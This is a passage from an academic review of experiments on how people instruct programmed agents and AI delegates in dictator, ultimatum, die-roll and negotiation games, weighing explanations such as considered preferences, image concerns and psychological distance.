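Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied 5,639 people who chose between two charitable donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, 17 per cent of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 7 per cent of those offered a person. In a second experiment with representative German and American samples, the figures were 28 and 18 per cent.

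These participants gave no instructions and had no money at stake, so the study can't show whether people ask an AI to be more or less fair than they are, though it is relevant to why people delegate. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent, and participants who had the AI available rated its moral abilities slightly higher (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Hüholt and Szech conclude that people facing a real burden convince themselves to trust the AI.

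Some of their other results fit that reading less well. Delegation to another person fell from 21 to 16 per cent when the donation became real, which they had not predicted. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who chose the AI said that it would decide better, while only 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, 4 per cent gave the first reason and 44 per cent the second. Many participants may simply have thought that a computer was good at comparing charities, though Hüholt and Szech could reply that believing in the AI's judgement is the excuse people need.

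Delegating to a machine can reduce the blame people receive from others. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had participants solve logic puzzles and then decide whether another person's payment would depend on the participant's own score or a delegate's. The person affected could then punish or reward the participant. When the delegate did badly, participants were punished less if it was a machine than if it was a human. Yet they did not delegate to machines more often. They apparently did not foresee that they would be punished less for doing so.

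Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* comes closest to linking the decision to delegate with how much people then give. Dictators divided $10 and could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35 per cent of dictators did so, and they transferred significantly less than the others.

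Since these dictators chose to involve the AI, they may already have differed from the rest. People with prosocial attitudes were the most likely to involve ChatGPT, and because they normally give more, this difference should have pushed the result the other way. But a usually generous person who wanted to keep the money this time would have had the most to gain from sharing the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a control condition with an ordinary program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of a seemingly responsible agent from that of extra distance. Dictators who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were more likely to involve it.

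### Agents that bargain

Negotiation studies are older, and their results are mixed. *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*, by Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, compared computer science students playing a trading game in 2004 with agents that fellow students had written. Players crossed a board of coloured squares, gave up a chip of the matching colour for each step, and could exchange chips beforehand. In one version, one player had every chip she needed, while each of the other three needed a chip that only she could supply. In her position, 11 per cent of the people exchanged nothing, compared with 81 per cent of the agents.

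The unhelpful agents also served their designers poorly. In that version of the game, agents averaged 70 points and people averaged 142. Only 11 of the 23 student teams produced an agent that the researchers could use, and Grosz and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The researchers told some teams that other players' results would count towards their own score, but this made no significant difference to the agents. The design documents showed that the teams had mostly ignored this rule. So the agents may have been unhelpful because their designers concentrated on reaching the goal and never wrote the code for helping, whereas a person playing the game can answer a request without having planned for it.

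Four years later, Katz and Kraus (2008), in *How Automated Agents Treat Humans and Other Automated Agents*, used a similar game with 147 students. The opponent needed two chips, offered nothing for them, and would finish ahead if it got them. But a player who sent the chips, worth 15 points each, earned 90 per cent of the opponent's 200-point prize. Among people who played directly and believed the opponent was human, 33 per cent sent the chips, compared with 68 per cent of the agents that students had written to face a human.

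Programming made people *more* willing to accept unequal treatment here, the reverse of what de Melo and colleagues found. Whether the agents were more selfish is debatable. They earned more for their principals by giving the opponent what it needed and dropping the norm of equal division, which the direct players had enforced at their own expense. Refusing also meant giving up far more here than turning down 3 tickets out of 20. When students knew that the opponent was a computer, direct players and agents did not differ significantly.

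People sometimes program agents to act as they would themselves. Lin (2010) cites large experiments by Chalamish, Sarne and Kraus in which people captured their own strategies in the agents they wrote for a set of simple games.

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) later studied deception in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. They asked 741 people to imagine an important negotiation, such as buying a house. Half imagined negotiating in person, and half imagined programming an agent to do it. People with an agent endorsed deceptive tactics more strongly, averaging 4.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.86 for those negotiating in person. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was largest among inexperienced negotiators, because experienced ones approved of deception whether or not they had an agent. A repeat with 173 people showed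 a similar difference, but it could easily have been due to chance (p = .18).

Jonathan Gratch, a co-author of this study, also worked on the experiments in which agents made people fairer. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The negotiation in this study was imaginary, and the scale counted hiding one's bottom line as deception, as well as lying outright. Someone who programs an agent to bluff may still want it to reach a fair price.

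In a third study, 190 people programmed an agent, negotiated for ten minutes against what they believed was somebody else's agent, and could then revise their own. Endorsement of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among people who faced a fair opponent. It rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among people who faced a tough one, though the rise was not significant on its own. The tough opponents had never lied, and rudeness made no reliable difference. People's instructions to an agent evidently depend in part on how somebody has just treated them.

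### What separates the two sets of results

The table compares the content of instructions with direct play. It leaves out experiments that measured only whether people delegate.

| Study | Task | Form of instruction | Effect of using an agent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Melo and colleagues | Offers in ultimatum and impunity games | A number | Fairer | 7.2 tickets of 20, against 6.4 |
| de Melo and colleagues | Answers to unfair offers | A list of answers | Fairer | 15 to 23 points fewer accepted |
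| de Melo and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma with cars | A program set in advance | More cooperative | Statistically significant |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Collective-risk dilemma | A rule or a ready-made agent | More cooperative | More groups reached the target |
| Treiman and colleagues | Answers to unfair offers | Training examples | Fairer | One-third to two-thirds of a standard deviation |
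| RC Trust | Dictator game | Several | More prosocial | Not reported |
| RC Trust | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, snowdrift | Several | Less cooperative | Not reported |
| Köbis and colleagues | Die roll | A rule | Less honest | 75% honest, against 95% |
| Köbis and colleagues | Die roll | Choice of training data | Less honest | 50%, against 95% |
| Köbis and colleagues | Die roll | A goal | Less honest | 12 to 16%, against 95% |
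| Köbis and colleagues | Die roll | A prompt | Less honest | 25% asked for cheating |
| Hamman and colleagues | Dictator game | None: choice of a human agent | Less generous | Often close to nothing |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | Dictator game | Transfer through ChatGPT, by choice | Less generous | Statistically significant |
| Grosz and colleagues | Trading chips | Program code | Less helpful | 81% exchanged nothing, against 11% |
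| Katz and Kraus | Trading with a stingy opponent | Program code | More tolerant of unequal treatment | 68% helped, against 33% |
| Mell and colleagues | Imagined negotiation | Ratings of tactics | More deceptive | 4.17 of 7, against 3.86 |

The vagueness of some instructions is the best-supported explanation for the differences. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to different forms of instruction within one task, and twice found the same order of honesty among the forms. But their evidence concerns lying. Whether a dial would also make people stingier in a dictator game is a guess until Terrucha and Köbis report their results for each form of instruction.

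The case for strategic dependence, where each player's best choice depends on the other's, is weaker. It rests on the contrast between the dictator game and the other three games in a single research programme, whose effect sizes are unknown. The experiments with cars and collective risk are evidence against it.

The idea that people are less honest but share more when they use agents is mostly a guess. It comes from comparing experiments that also differ in their stakes, in who bears the loss and in how well people behave without an agent. Hamman and colleagues found that sharing can collapse too, although their principals chose an agent and did not have to instruct it. A proper test would give the same people the same dial for instructing an agent in two tasks, one where lying is rewarded and one where they decide how much to give.

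## The view that instructions express considered preferences

People may program agents to act more fairly than they would themselves because an instruction is closer to what they would choose after reflection. Someone who writes a shop's refund policy before any customer has complained can consider what would be reasonable for everyone, without facing an angry customer or the prospect of losing money. Similarly, a principal who programs an agent decides before the agent has to act, so the gain she could take at once is less prominent in her mind. She also needs a rule that works across cases, so she draws on principles she already accepts, such as equal division.

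De Melo and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. Their best evidence is that the strategy method had about the same effect on responders as programming an agent. In a short version of the article, they take this to suggest that deciding ahead of time makes people act more fairly.

The idea that planning makes people more thoughtful is older than software agents. Reinhard Selten, the economist who introduced the strategy method in 1967, wanted to elicit thoughtful behaviour. Brandts and Charness report that his participants first played the game directly, then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise.

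### From 21 offers to one threshold

In direct play, a responder offered 3 tickets out of 20 only has to choose between 3 tickets and none. She may dislike the division and still accept it.

Now suppose she has to write "accept" or "refuse" next to every offer from 0 to 20. The equal split is easy to accept, and she loses nothing by refusing 0. But she can't consider 3 alone, because 2 and 4 are on the same page. If she accepts 3, it would be odd to refuse 4, which gives her more tickets and is closer to an equal split. By the same reasoning, once she accepts an offer, she should accept every higher one up to 10, and those above 10 too if she doesn't mind being favoured.

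There are 2²¹ ways to fill in the list, or about 2.1 million. Only 22 of them meet this condition. She can accept everything at or above a whole-number threshold from 0 to 20, or refuse everything. If she wants to be consistent, she therefore has only to choose a threshold instead of making 21 separate decisions.

Most thresholds are hard to defend. A responder who draws the line between 3 and 4 has to explain why 4 is acceptable and 3 is not. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people rely on social norms to choose a threshold, and the obvious norm here is an equal split. This norm raises the threshold towards 10, so a responder who would have accepted 3 on the spot instructs her agent to refuse it.

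Some evidence suggests that people are more consistent when they decide in advance. In an auction experiment that Brandts and Charness review, bids were more likely to rise steadily with the value of the goods when people listed their bids beforehand. But people can be consistent without having a single threshold for accepting offers. A strict believer in equal division could refuse an offer of 17 tickets as well as an offer of 3, and *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* is about such strategies.

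Consistency alone also can't make people fair. "Accept anything above zero" is a consistent rule that a selfish responder can easily defend. The list leads to fairness only if people think of equal division as the principle to follow, and sometimes they think of a different one.

In *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, Columbus and Böhm (2021) had 1,088 people in Germany play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could send any part of €10 to the other, and the experimenters doubled the amount sent. Participants guessed what the other player would send and made a single decision. They then filled in a table of what they would send in response to each whole-euro amount. On average, they sent €5.94 in the single decision but €4.72 in the row of the table that matched their guess. In a second study, other people judged that the most appropriate choice was to send half in the single decision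 and to match the other player's amount in the table.

The table directed people to the principle of reciprocity, which made those who expected little from others less generous. Everyone made the single decision first, so the order may explain part of the drop in generosity. It isn't obvious which of the two principles is the considered one.

### What happens when people state their choices in advance

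Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz proposed in 1990 that the strategy method makes people give more weight to fairness. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) found support for this in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, which analysed 75 results from 37 papers. In experiments that used the strategy method, proposers offered larger shares and responders rejected offers about 13 percentage points more often.

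That second figure rests on perhaps three strategy-method results. Only about 12 of the 75 results used that method, and nine results had no usable refusal rate, which Oosterbeek and colleagues attribute to how strategy-method studies report their data. The analysis also compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, Chen and Schonger (2023) had 78 responders decide on a share of 50 cents, either directly or in advance (the strategy method). The proposers did not know which method was used. In direct play, 92 per cent of responders accepted, about 20 percentage points more than under the strategy method. The sample is small, but the result agrees with de Melo and colleagues' findings.

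However, the survey by Brandts and Charness found no difference between the two methods in 16 of 29 comparisons, a clear difference in 4, and mixed results in 9. In all five studies that measured punishment or refusals, people were more lenient when they decided in advance. The table gives the rates at which responders punished or refused in four of these studies. In the fifth, cooperators' sanctions on defectors were nearly twice as high in direct play.

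| What the responder reacted to | Direct play | Strategy method |
|---|---|---|
| An unequal offer in a simplified ultimatum game | 44% | 30% |
| An offer of 2 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | 100% | 61% |
| An unfavourable move after a deceptive message | 56% | 28% |
| A selfish move, when punishing it was cheap | 42% | 0% |

If the method made no difference, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five studies found a difference in this direction. An offer of 2 out of 10 is nearly as unfair as the offers of 2 or 3 out of 20 in de Melo's experiments, where deciding in advance made responders stricter. Nobody has convincingly explained why these results conflict.

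The largest experiment found neither effect. In *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, Zhuoqiong Chen and Marcus Roel report that people refused unfair offers about equally often under both methods. Those who decided in advance were less likely to refuse fair offers or to reward a player who had just defected, and the researchers think this is because they made fewer mistakes. If so, deciding in advance makes people more careful but not fairer. However, rewarding a defector could be generosity rather than a mistake.

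The evidence on kindness is even less favourable to this view. In a trust game, one player can pass money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the second player decides how much to return. *The strategy method lowers measured trustworthy behavior* (Casari and Cason, 2009) found that second players were less trustworthy when they decided in advance than in direct play, while first players were about equally trusting under both methods. Second players returned 7.4 units on average when deciding in advance and 12.6 in direct play, according to the survey by Brandts and Charness. Chen and Schonger found that responders returned three times as much in direct play. But in a 2007 experiment by Sara Solnick, also in the survey, second players returned about 30 per cent under either method.

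Stating choices in advance does not generally make people fairer. It has made responders stricter in some ultimatum experiments and more lenient in others, and in two trust experiments it led people to keep more of the money others had entrusted to them. The fairer answers in de Melo's experiments therefore need a more specific explanation than advance planning.

### The proposer's single number

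The 2018 article's results are also hard to explain by consistency. Each proposer entered a single number and had no list of cases to reconcile, yet those with agents still offered slightly more than those without.

This result was only just significant, so a defender of the consistency explanation could dismiss it as chance. But other findings also suggest that the list is not what matters. All the strategy-method studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues included asked responders only for the lowest offer they would accept. That question already implied a threshold, so responders didn't have to work through a list.

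Chen and Schonger compared the two formats directly in a laboratory experiment with 418 people. Some responders answered every possible offer, and others stated only a threshold. The results were similar, and the people who stated a threshold were, if anything, slightly stricter, accepting about 4 percentage points fewer offers. (Their laboratory comparison with direct play is less secure, because it depends on how they adjust for the size of the offers, but this doesn't affect the comparison of the two formats.)

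Longer lists don't seem to have larger effects either, though they should if people became fairer by reconciling many cases. In the survey by Brandts and Charness, four of the 13 comparisons with at most two options found a clear difference. None of the 16 with three or more options did, though six had mixed results.

A better reply is that people are fairer through an agent because their own gain is less salient, meaning that it takes up less of their attention. This requires no list. Suppose a proposer in the impunity game puts a weight *s* on each ticket she keeps, and her dislike of an unequal split is (10 − *x*)²/8 when she offers *x* tickets. She chooses the offer that maximises

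*s*(20 − *x*) − (10 − *x*)²/8,

which is *x* = 10 − 4*s*. With a weight of 1 she offers 6. If programming an agent makes her own tickets half as prominent, the weight falls to ½ and she offers 8. As a responder in the ultimatum game, she accepts *x* tickets if *sx* is greater than (10 − *x*)²/8, so the lowest offer she accepts rises from 5 to 6. The numbers are invented, but they show that one change in attention can raise both offers and standards, even though she dislikes inequality exactly as much as before.

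There is some evidence for this mechanism. In the later experiments with self-driving cars, the same team traced the extra cooperation to the selfish reward being less prominent. A 1996 experiment by Sally Blount and Max Bazerman is also consistent with this explanation. According to Brandts and Charness, responders who stated the smallest share of $10 they would accept asked for $4.00 on average, whereas those who made a series of choices about specific offers would accept $2.33. When someone has to choose between $3 and nothing, the $3 is hard to ignore. De Melo and colleagues cite this experiment for nearly the opposite conclusion, that people are fairer when they consider offers one at a time, but the figures in Brandts and Charness's survey don't support that reading.

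Like money, anger and gratitude can be vivid in the moment. A responder may be angry about an insulting offer, and a player may be grateful to someone who has just trusted them with money. If deciding in advance weakens these feelings too, people will punish less and return less, as they did in several of the experiments above. The effect on fairness would then depend on which feeling was strongest in direct play. This could explain why the results vary so much, but it is a guess made after the fact. Brandts and Charness found no clear sign that the two methods differ more in games that arouse emotions, except where people could punish.

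The die-roll experiments are harder to explain with either mechanism. Principals who wrote rules had a complete list and some distance from the moment, like the responders in the ticket games, yet more of them cheated than in direct play. Taking people out of the moment and asking them for a rule is evidently not enough to make them follow their principles.

### More thought, and approval after thought

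Even if programming an agent makes people think more, they may not endorse the resulting choice on reflection. They may also endorse a choice they made with little thought. Endorsement on reflection is a reason to treat a choice as the one that should count, and more thought alone doesn't provide that reason.

A principal can think hard about a choice and later reject it. She might spend ten minutes composing an excuse for keeping 18 tickets, or set her threshold at 10 because it looks neat, then regret having refused 9. Someone else can split the tickets equally without thinking and still approve of it years later.

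Salience makes the gap between the two claims easy to see. In the example above, the proposer offers 6 when she gives her own tickets full weight and 8 when she gives them half weight. Perhaps the tickets distracted her in direct play, and the offer of 8 reflects what she really cares about. Or perhaps, while programming, she forgot how much she would like to win the prize. The formula and the experimental results fit both descriptions equally well.

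Consistent answers are ambiguous in the same way. In 2019, Chen and Roel registered *Strategy vs. direct-response method* to test, among other possibilities, whether people are unable to fully separate hypothetical cases. A responder who expects a selfish offer might let that expectation influence her answer to a generous one. Her answers would then be similar because she had not thought about each case properly, but an observer could easily mistake the similarity for a principle.

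A single set of answers also doesn't show that somebody has a stable principle. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022), people played eight versions of the game with different payoffs. Few second movers were willing to repay cooperation in all eight, and most changed their strategy between versions. They need not have been inconsistent, since a person may sincerely believe in returning a favour unless it costs too much. But it would be risky to infer a general commitment to fairness from what someone tells an agent to do with 20 tickets.

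The two claims also need different evidence. Experiments that limit or extend thinking time provide evidence about the process. To find out what people endorse, researchers would have to show them both the instruction and the direct choice, explain the consequences of each, and ask which they stand by. De Melo and colleagues inferred deliberation from the choices and did not report asking participants this question. A responder who had programmed her agent to refuse 3 tickets might have defended the refusal or said she would rather have had the tickets.

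## The view that instructions are chosen to look good

People may also write fair instructions because fair instructions make them look good. Someone who accepts 3 tickets out of 20 can tell herself afterwards that she clicked too quickly or needed the tickets that day. She can't use those excuses if she has written "accept" next to 3, and anyone who reads the instruction can see what she will put up with. If she cares about what it reveals, she may write a fairer instruction than she would follow herself.

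De Melo and colleagues explained their first results this way in 2016. They described an agent as a lasting representation of its owner's values that will probably deal with many people, so the owner has to consider her reputation as well as the current deal.

A fundraising experiment by Maja Adena and Steffen Huck suggests that people dislike putting a selfish choice on record. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) describe the experiment in *Identity as Self-Image*. Customers booking opera tickets online saw an appeal for disadvantaged schoolchildren. Some had to tick "I have donated already" or "No, thank you" to continue without donating, while others could simply continue. Donations were significantly lower in the second group. The opera house knew who had donated in either case, so the customers who had to tick a box were probably not trying to impress it. They seem to have avoided an explicit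 refusal for their own sake.

### Reputation with others and with oneself

The standard economic model of such motives comes from Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). People in the model differ in how altruistic and how greedy they are, and they also care about their reputation or self-respect. In a simple version, which Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, use, a person does a good deed if

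*v* − *c* + *μ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀) > 0.

Here *v* is how much she values the deed for its own sake, and *c* is what she gives up by doing it. Observers form an opinion *r*₁ of her character if she does the deed and *r*₀ if she doesn't. *μ* measures how much their opinion matters to her, and it rises when more people can see what she does.

Suppose refusing an unfair offer is worth 1 to a responder and costs her 3. If nobody is judging her, she will accept. But if observers rate people who refuse 7 out of 10 for principle, and people who accept only 4, she will refuse if each point is worth more than two-thirds of a unit to her.

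People earn less esteem for a good deed when something other than kindness could explain it. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why paying people for good deeds can backfire, because payment makes observers doubt the motive. Fear of refusal should raise similar doubts about a generous offer in the ultimatum game but not in the impunity game, so a proposer who wants her agent to make her look good has more reason to be generous in the impunity game. The 2016 experiment found no reliable sign of this, though it could have missed a modest difference.

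The observer can also be the person herself, which economists call self-signaling. In this theory, she knows her motives only while she is acting. Later she remembers what she did but not how tempted or sympathetic she felt, so she judges her character by her actions. She therefore has a reason to act well now so that she can think well of herself later, even if nobody else finds out.

Some evidence suggests that self-image matters in private. Bénabou and Henkel report that dictators still give money away in double-blind experiments, in which not even the experimenters can link a choice to a person. Altruism could also explain such giving, but it doesn't explain why people avoid finding out whether they are hurting somebody. In a double-blind version of the moral wiggle room experiment, Larson and Capra found that 53 per cent of participants chose not to find out. But Exley and Kessler found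 that many people still avoided the information when the money at stake went to a third person instead of the dictator, so that ignorance no longer served as an excuse for selfishness. The researchers concluded that self-image explained only between 19 and 34 per cent of the avoidance.

### When principles are cheap to state

A principal who writes an instruction also has a cheaper way to look good than someone who acts, because the situation she writes about may never arise. Let *s* be the satisfaction she gets from stating a principle, whether it comes from other people's esteem, from her own, or simply from speaking her mind. In direct play, with the unfair offer in front of her, she refuses if

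*v* − *c* + *s* > 0.

If she writes the instruction beforehand, and the offer will come with probability *q*, she instructs her agent to refuse if

*q*(*v* − *c*) + *s* > 0.

Suppose that *v* = 1, *c* = 3, *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1. In direct play, refusing gives her 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, so she accepts. Instructing her agent in advance to refuse gives her 0.1 × (1 − 3) + 0.5 = 0.3, so she does that. She gets the same satisfaction from acting on principle in both cases, but the expected loss is a tenth as large when she decides in advance. With these values, she will instruct her agent to refuse any offer whose chance of arriving is below one in four, but will accept the same offer herself if it arrives. The same values produce both choices, so she isn't confused or inconsistent.

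The probability *q* matters only because it does not multiply *s*. Refusing has its cost *c* and its benefit *v* only if the offer comes, but she gets the satisfaction of stating the principle either way. If she felt that satisfaction only when her agent refused an offer, the condition would be *q*(*v* − *c* + *s*) > 0, which gives the same answer as direct play for any *q* above zero.

If *s* comes from other people's esteem, however, the low cost of stating a principle can also reduce *s*, because observers learn little from a principle that anyone can afford to state. *Ex-ante Commitments to “Give if you Win” Exceed Donations After a Win* (Kellner, Reinstein and Riener, 2018) applies this reasoning to charity pledges. Suppose that a reputation for generosity is worth €2 to a selfish person. If the charity always collects, a generous person can set herself apart by pledging just over €2,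 because a selfish person won't pay that much to look generous. If the charity collects only half the time, a €2 pledge costs €1 on average, so she has to pledge more than €4 to set herself apart. Uncertain collection therefore makes generous people promise more and leaves selfish people's pledges unchanged. In a ticket game, though, a responder can't keep raising her demands this way without asking for more than an equal share.

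### Changing the odds

Voting is a familiar example of a choice that will probably have no effect. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue that large electorates are more likely than small ones to choose the option that voters consider moral. A single voter hardly ever decides a large election, so voting against her own interests barely lowers her expected payoff, and she still gets the satisfaction of voting for what is right. Their experimental evidence was consistent with this.

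Part of the bias in their theory comes from turnout. As a vote becomes less likely to decide the result, the people who still vote are increasingly those who care most about expressing their morals. This part of the bias doesn't apply to most experiments with agents, because everyone assigned to an agent had to instruct it.

Grossman (2015), in *Self-signaling and social-signaling in giving*, tested the idea in a dictator game. Dictators chose between two divisions of money, and chance could then overrule them. Grossman varied how likely this was and what an observer would learn. A dictator who wants to think well of herself should give more when her choice is less likely to count, because she still knows what she chose and is less likely to lose money by it. The same is true of a dictator who wants to impress others, if they can see her choice. If they see only the final division, they can't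 be sure that a generous one was her doing, so she has less reason to choose it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving*, reports little evidence of self-signaling and stronger evidence of social-signaling, particularly among people who were unlikely to be selfish anyway. But Kellner and colleagues write that the chance of being overruled had no large or significant effect, whatever the observer could see. This result counts against cheap expression, especially the private kind, which should appear under every condition.

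Five experiments by Kellner and colleagues, with 1,363 people in total, look more favourable to this view at first. The researchers asked some participants to promise a donation if they won a small lottery, and asked others to donate after they had won. Those who promised beforehand committed 25 per cent more. The difference went in the same direction in all five experiments but was clearly significant in only two.

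But the two groups differed in more than the odds. People who have already won may feel a donation as a loss, while those still waiting for the draw have nothing to lose yet. Kellner and colleagues show that loss aversion can predict the same result. In one of their laboratory conditions, which isolates the odds better, participants knew their income and there was a 50 per cent chance that the experimenters would collect the donation. The uncertainty about collection had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to reveal a modest one.

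Low odds may also make people *more* selfish. *Actions and the Self* contrasts self-signaling with the tendency to use uncertainty as an excuse. A principal who thinks that an unfair offer is unlikely might tell herself that her answer hardly matters and ignore her principles. If some people react like this while others enjoy giving a principled answer that will probably never take effect, the average answer could stay the same as the odds fall.

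### A direct question and a list of prices

The 2024 experiment by Bénabou and colleagues compares a single decision with a list of decisions, much as the ticket experiments do. At the University of Bonn, 697 people chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation to an Indian charity, enough to treat five tuberculosis patients and, on average, save one life. Some made a single choice between the donation and €100. Others chose between the donation and each of 21 amounts from €0 to €200, knowing that a random draw would decide which of their choices could count.

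The researchers also varied who would know what each participant chose. In the anonymous condition, a randomly selected participant handed out sealed envelopes, so that even the experimenters couldn't connect a choice with a person. In the public condition, participants had to read their choice aloud to a committee of three students, who rated how prosocial it was.

Bénabou and colleagues predicted that the list would make people less generous when image mattered little and more generous when it mattered a lot. An invented example shows why. Alice would give up as much as €170 to save a life, Bob €90 and Carl €50, and both men want to look as good as Alice.

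If someone asks Bob directly to give up €100, he can match Alice by paying €10 more than the life is worth to him. To match her on the list, he has to turn down every amount up to €170. The draw has a 40 per cent chance of falling between €90 and €170, where he overpays by €40 on average, so looking like Alice costs him an average of €16. If her reputation is worth €12 to him, he chooses the donation when asked directly but not at €100 on the list.

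Carl would overpay by €50 if asked directly. On the list he has a 60 per cent chance of overpaying by €60 on average, which comes to €36. If a committee is watching and Alice's reputation is now worth €40, he turns down €100 on the list but would take it if asked directly. (In the full model, Alice raises her own price to stay ahead of the others.)

The table shows the percentage of people who chose to save a life over taking €100.

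| | Direct question | List of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| In front of a committee | 62.5% | 71.9% |

The percentages follow the predicted pattern. Neither of the two gaps between the methods quite reaches the usual standard of significance (p = .065 and p = .070), but the committee's effect was clearly larger for people with a list, by about 20 percentage points. A further experiment offered 366 people a voucher for the university shop instead of a life-saving donation. The two methods gave similar results in that experiment, so people don't simply find lists confusing.

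The committee also increased the share of people who turned down every amount on the list, from 26 to 44 per cent. Many of these people would evidently have accepted one of the amounts in private. An instruction without exceptions is therefore weak evidence that its writer holds an absolute principle if the writer expected others to see it.

The anonymous row is the most relevant to the agent experiments. De Melo and colleagues also had responders fill in a list of 21 decisions anonymously, and the list made them stricter about unfair offers. In Bonn, a list made people less willing to give up money for a good deed unless somebody was watching. The comparison isn't exact, because the Bonn list varied only the price of the same good deed, while a higher offer on the ticket list is both less unfair and a bigger loss to refuse. Still, the most detailed image model doesn't obviously explain why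 an anonymous list should have made responders stricter.

### Anonymous participants

By 2018, de Melo and colleagues had come to doubt their original explanation. Participants knew that the game was fully anonymous, so an unfair choice couldn't damage their reputation. They also knew they would meet each opponent only once, so they couldn't benefit from a good reputation in later rounds. De Melo and colleagues still thought it plausible that social image affects how people program agents in other settings. The 2016 paper had also described its experiment as fully anonymous, so the change was in how they interpreted the results.

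A defender of the image view can reply that anonymity counts only against a concern for public reputation. Participants may still have wanted to think well of themselves. They may also have wanted to look good to the researchers, who they knew would read their answers, even if without names attached.

The reply shows that image could matter in these experiments, but not why it would matter more with an agent. The same researchers read the choices of people who played directly, and those people would remember their choices just as well. The agent also didn't represent anyone's values for long, since it made or answered one offer in each game and then disappeared.

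People gave human and computer delegates about equally principled instructions in the ticket games and the die-roll task, and their instructions about taxes were only slightly more honest when the delegate was human. If people chose instructions to look good, they should have been more principled with a human, who will read the instructions and may form an opinion. Concern for the delegate's opinion is therefore unlikely to be a large part of the explanation.

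The idea that people were expressing disapproval when they had little to lose explains the results better, at least for the responders. They didn't know which of the 21 offers they would get, so writing "refuse" next to 3 tickets probably seemed to risk little. Responders who used the strategy method faced the same odds without an agent and were just as strict. The effect also appeared in the impunity game, where a refusal can only express disapproval.

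In several other experiments with the strategy method, people who decided in advance punished less or returned less money. This is evidence against the view that people choose fair instructions because they are an inexpensive way to look good, since that motive should apply equally in those experiments.

The proposers' results don't fit this view either. A proposer with an agent entered one offer, which the agent was certain to make, so *q* = 1 and the two conditions above are identical. If using an agent doesn't change *s*, the image view predicts the same offer with or without one, yet proposers offered slightly more through an agent. Even if that small difference was due to chance, people who programmed cars in advance also cooperated more than drivers did, and their programs took effect in the game. To explain these results, the image view has to assume that an agent raises *s*, meaning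 that people get more satisfaction from stating a principle through an agent than from acting on it themselves. Nobody has measured whether they do.

The image view could also explain why people ask for more cheating when their instructions can stay vague. But cheating was more common among people who wrote explicit rules for the die roll than among those who reported their own rolls. If a legible record makes people behave better, the rule writers should have been at least as honest.

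### Separating the audience from the odds

To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary the audience and the odds separately within one instruction task. Grossman's experiment comes closest, but it had no agents. In such an experiment, responders would program an agent to answer offers, and the experimenters would tell them how likely an offer of 3 tickets is. Some responders would give their instructions under double-blind conditions, and others would know that a group of people will read theirs. The table shows what the responder from the earlier example would write if an audience raised *s* from 0.5 to 1.5.

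| Chance that the offer comes | In private | With an audience |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse (0.3) | Refuse (1.3) |
| 50% | Accept (−0.5) | Refuse (0.5) |
| 90% | Accept (−1.3) | Accept (−0.3) |

If people write strict instructions to look good and to express disapproval of unfair offers while risking little money, they should tell their agents to refuse an offer less often when it is more likely to be made, and more often when they have an audience. If they write what they would endorse on reflection, neither the likelihood of the offer nor the audience should matter much, although they might think harder about offers they expect to receive.

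Another group could play directly, responding to a real offer of 3 tickets while knowing that their answer has only a one in ten chance of counting. They would have no agent and no list to fill in, but they would expect to lose as little by refusing as a principal who thinks the offer unlikely. If they refused as often as the principals did, the small expected loss alone could explain the strict instructions.

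## The view that distance from the consequences makes fairness easier

Most people find it easier to promise a favour for next month than to do one this afternoon. Someone programming an agent may write a fair instruction for a similar reason. She writes it before she has to give anything up, so her own gain seems remote and tempts her less. On this view, she may be fair even if she doesn't care how the instruction looks and has thought no harder than someone who plays directly.

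### From remote events to moral principles

This idea usually rests on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. According to the theory, the more distant an event seems in time, space, likelihood or social relation, the more abstractly people picture it, keeping the purpose of an action and dropping the details. For example, they would think of locking a door next year as making the house safe, but of locking it now as turning a key.

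In the theory, moral principles count for more at a distance because they are abstract, while selfish motives tend to be among the details. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, gives an example in its report on Jens Agerström's doctoral thesis. Someone who imagines giving blood in the distant future thinks mainly of helping others, but someone who imagines giving it soon thinks of the needle. Similarly, a principal might ask how people ought to divide 20 tickets, while a responder in direct play asks whether she wants these 3. De Melo and colleagues suggested in 2018 that programming an agent might work this way.

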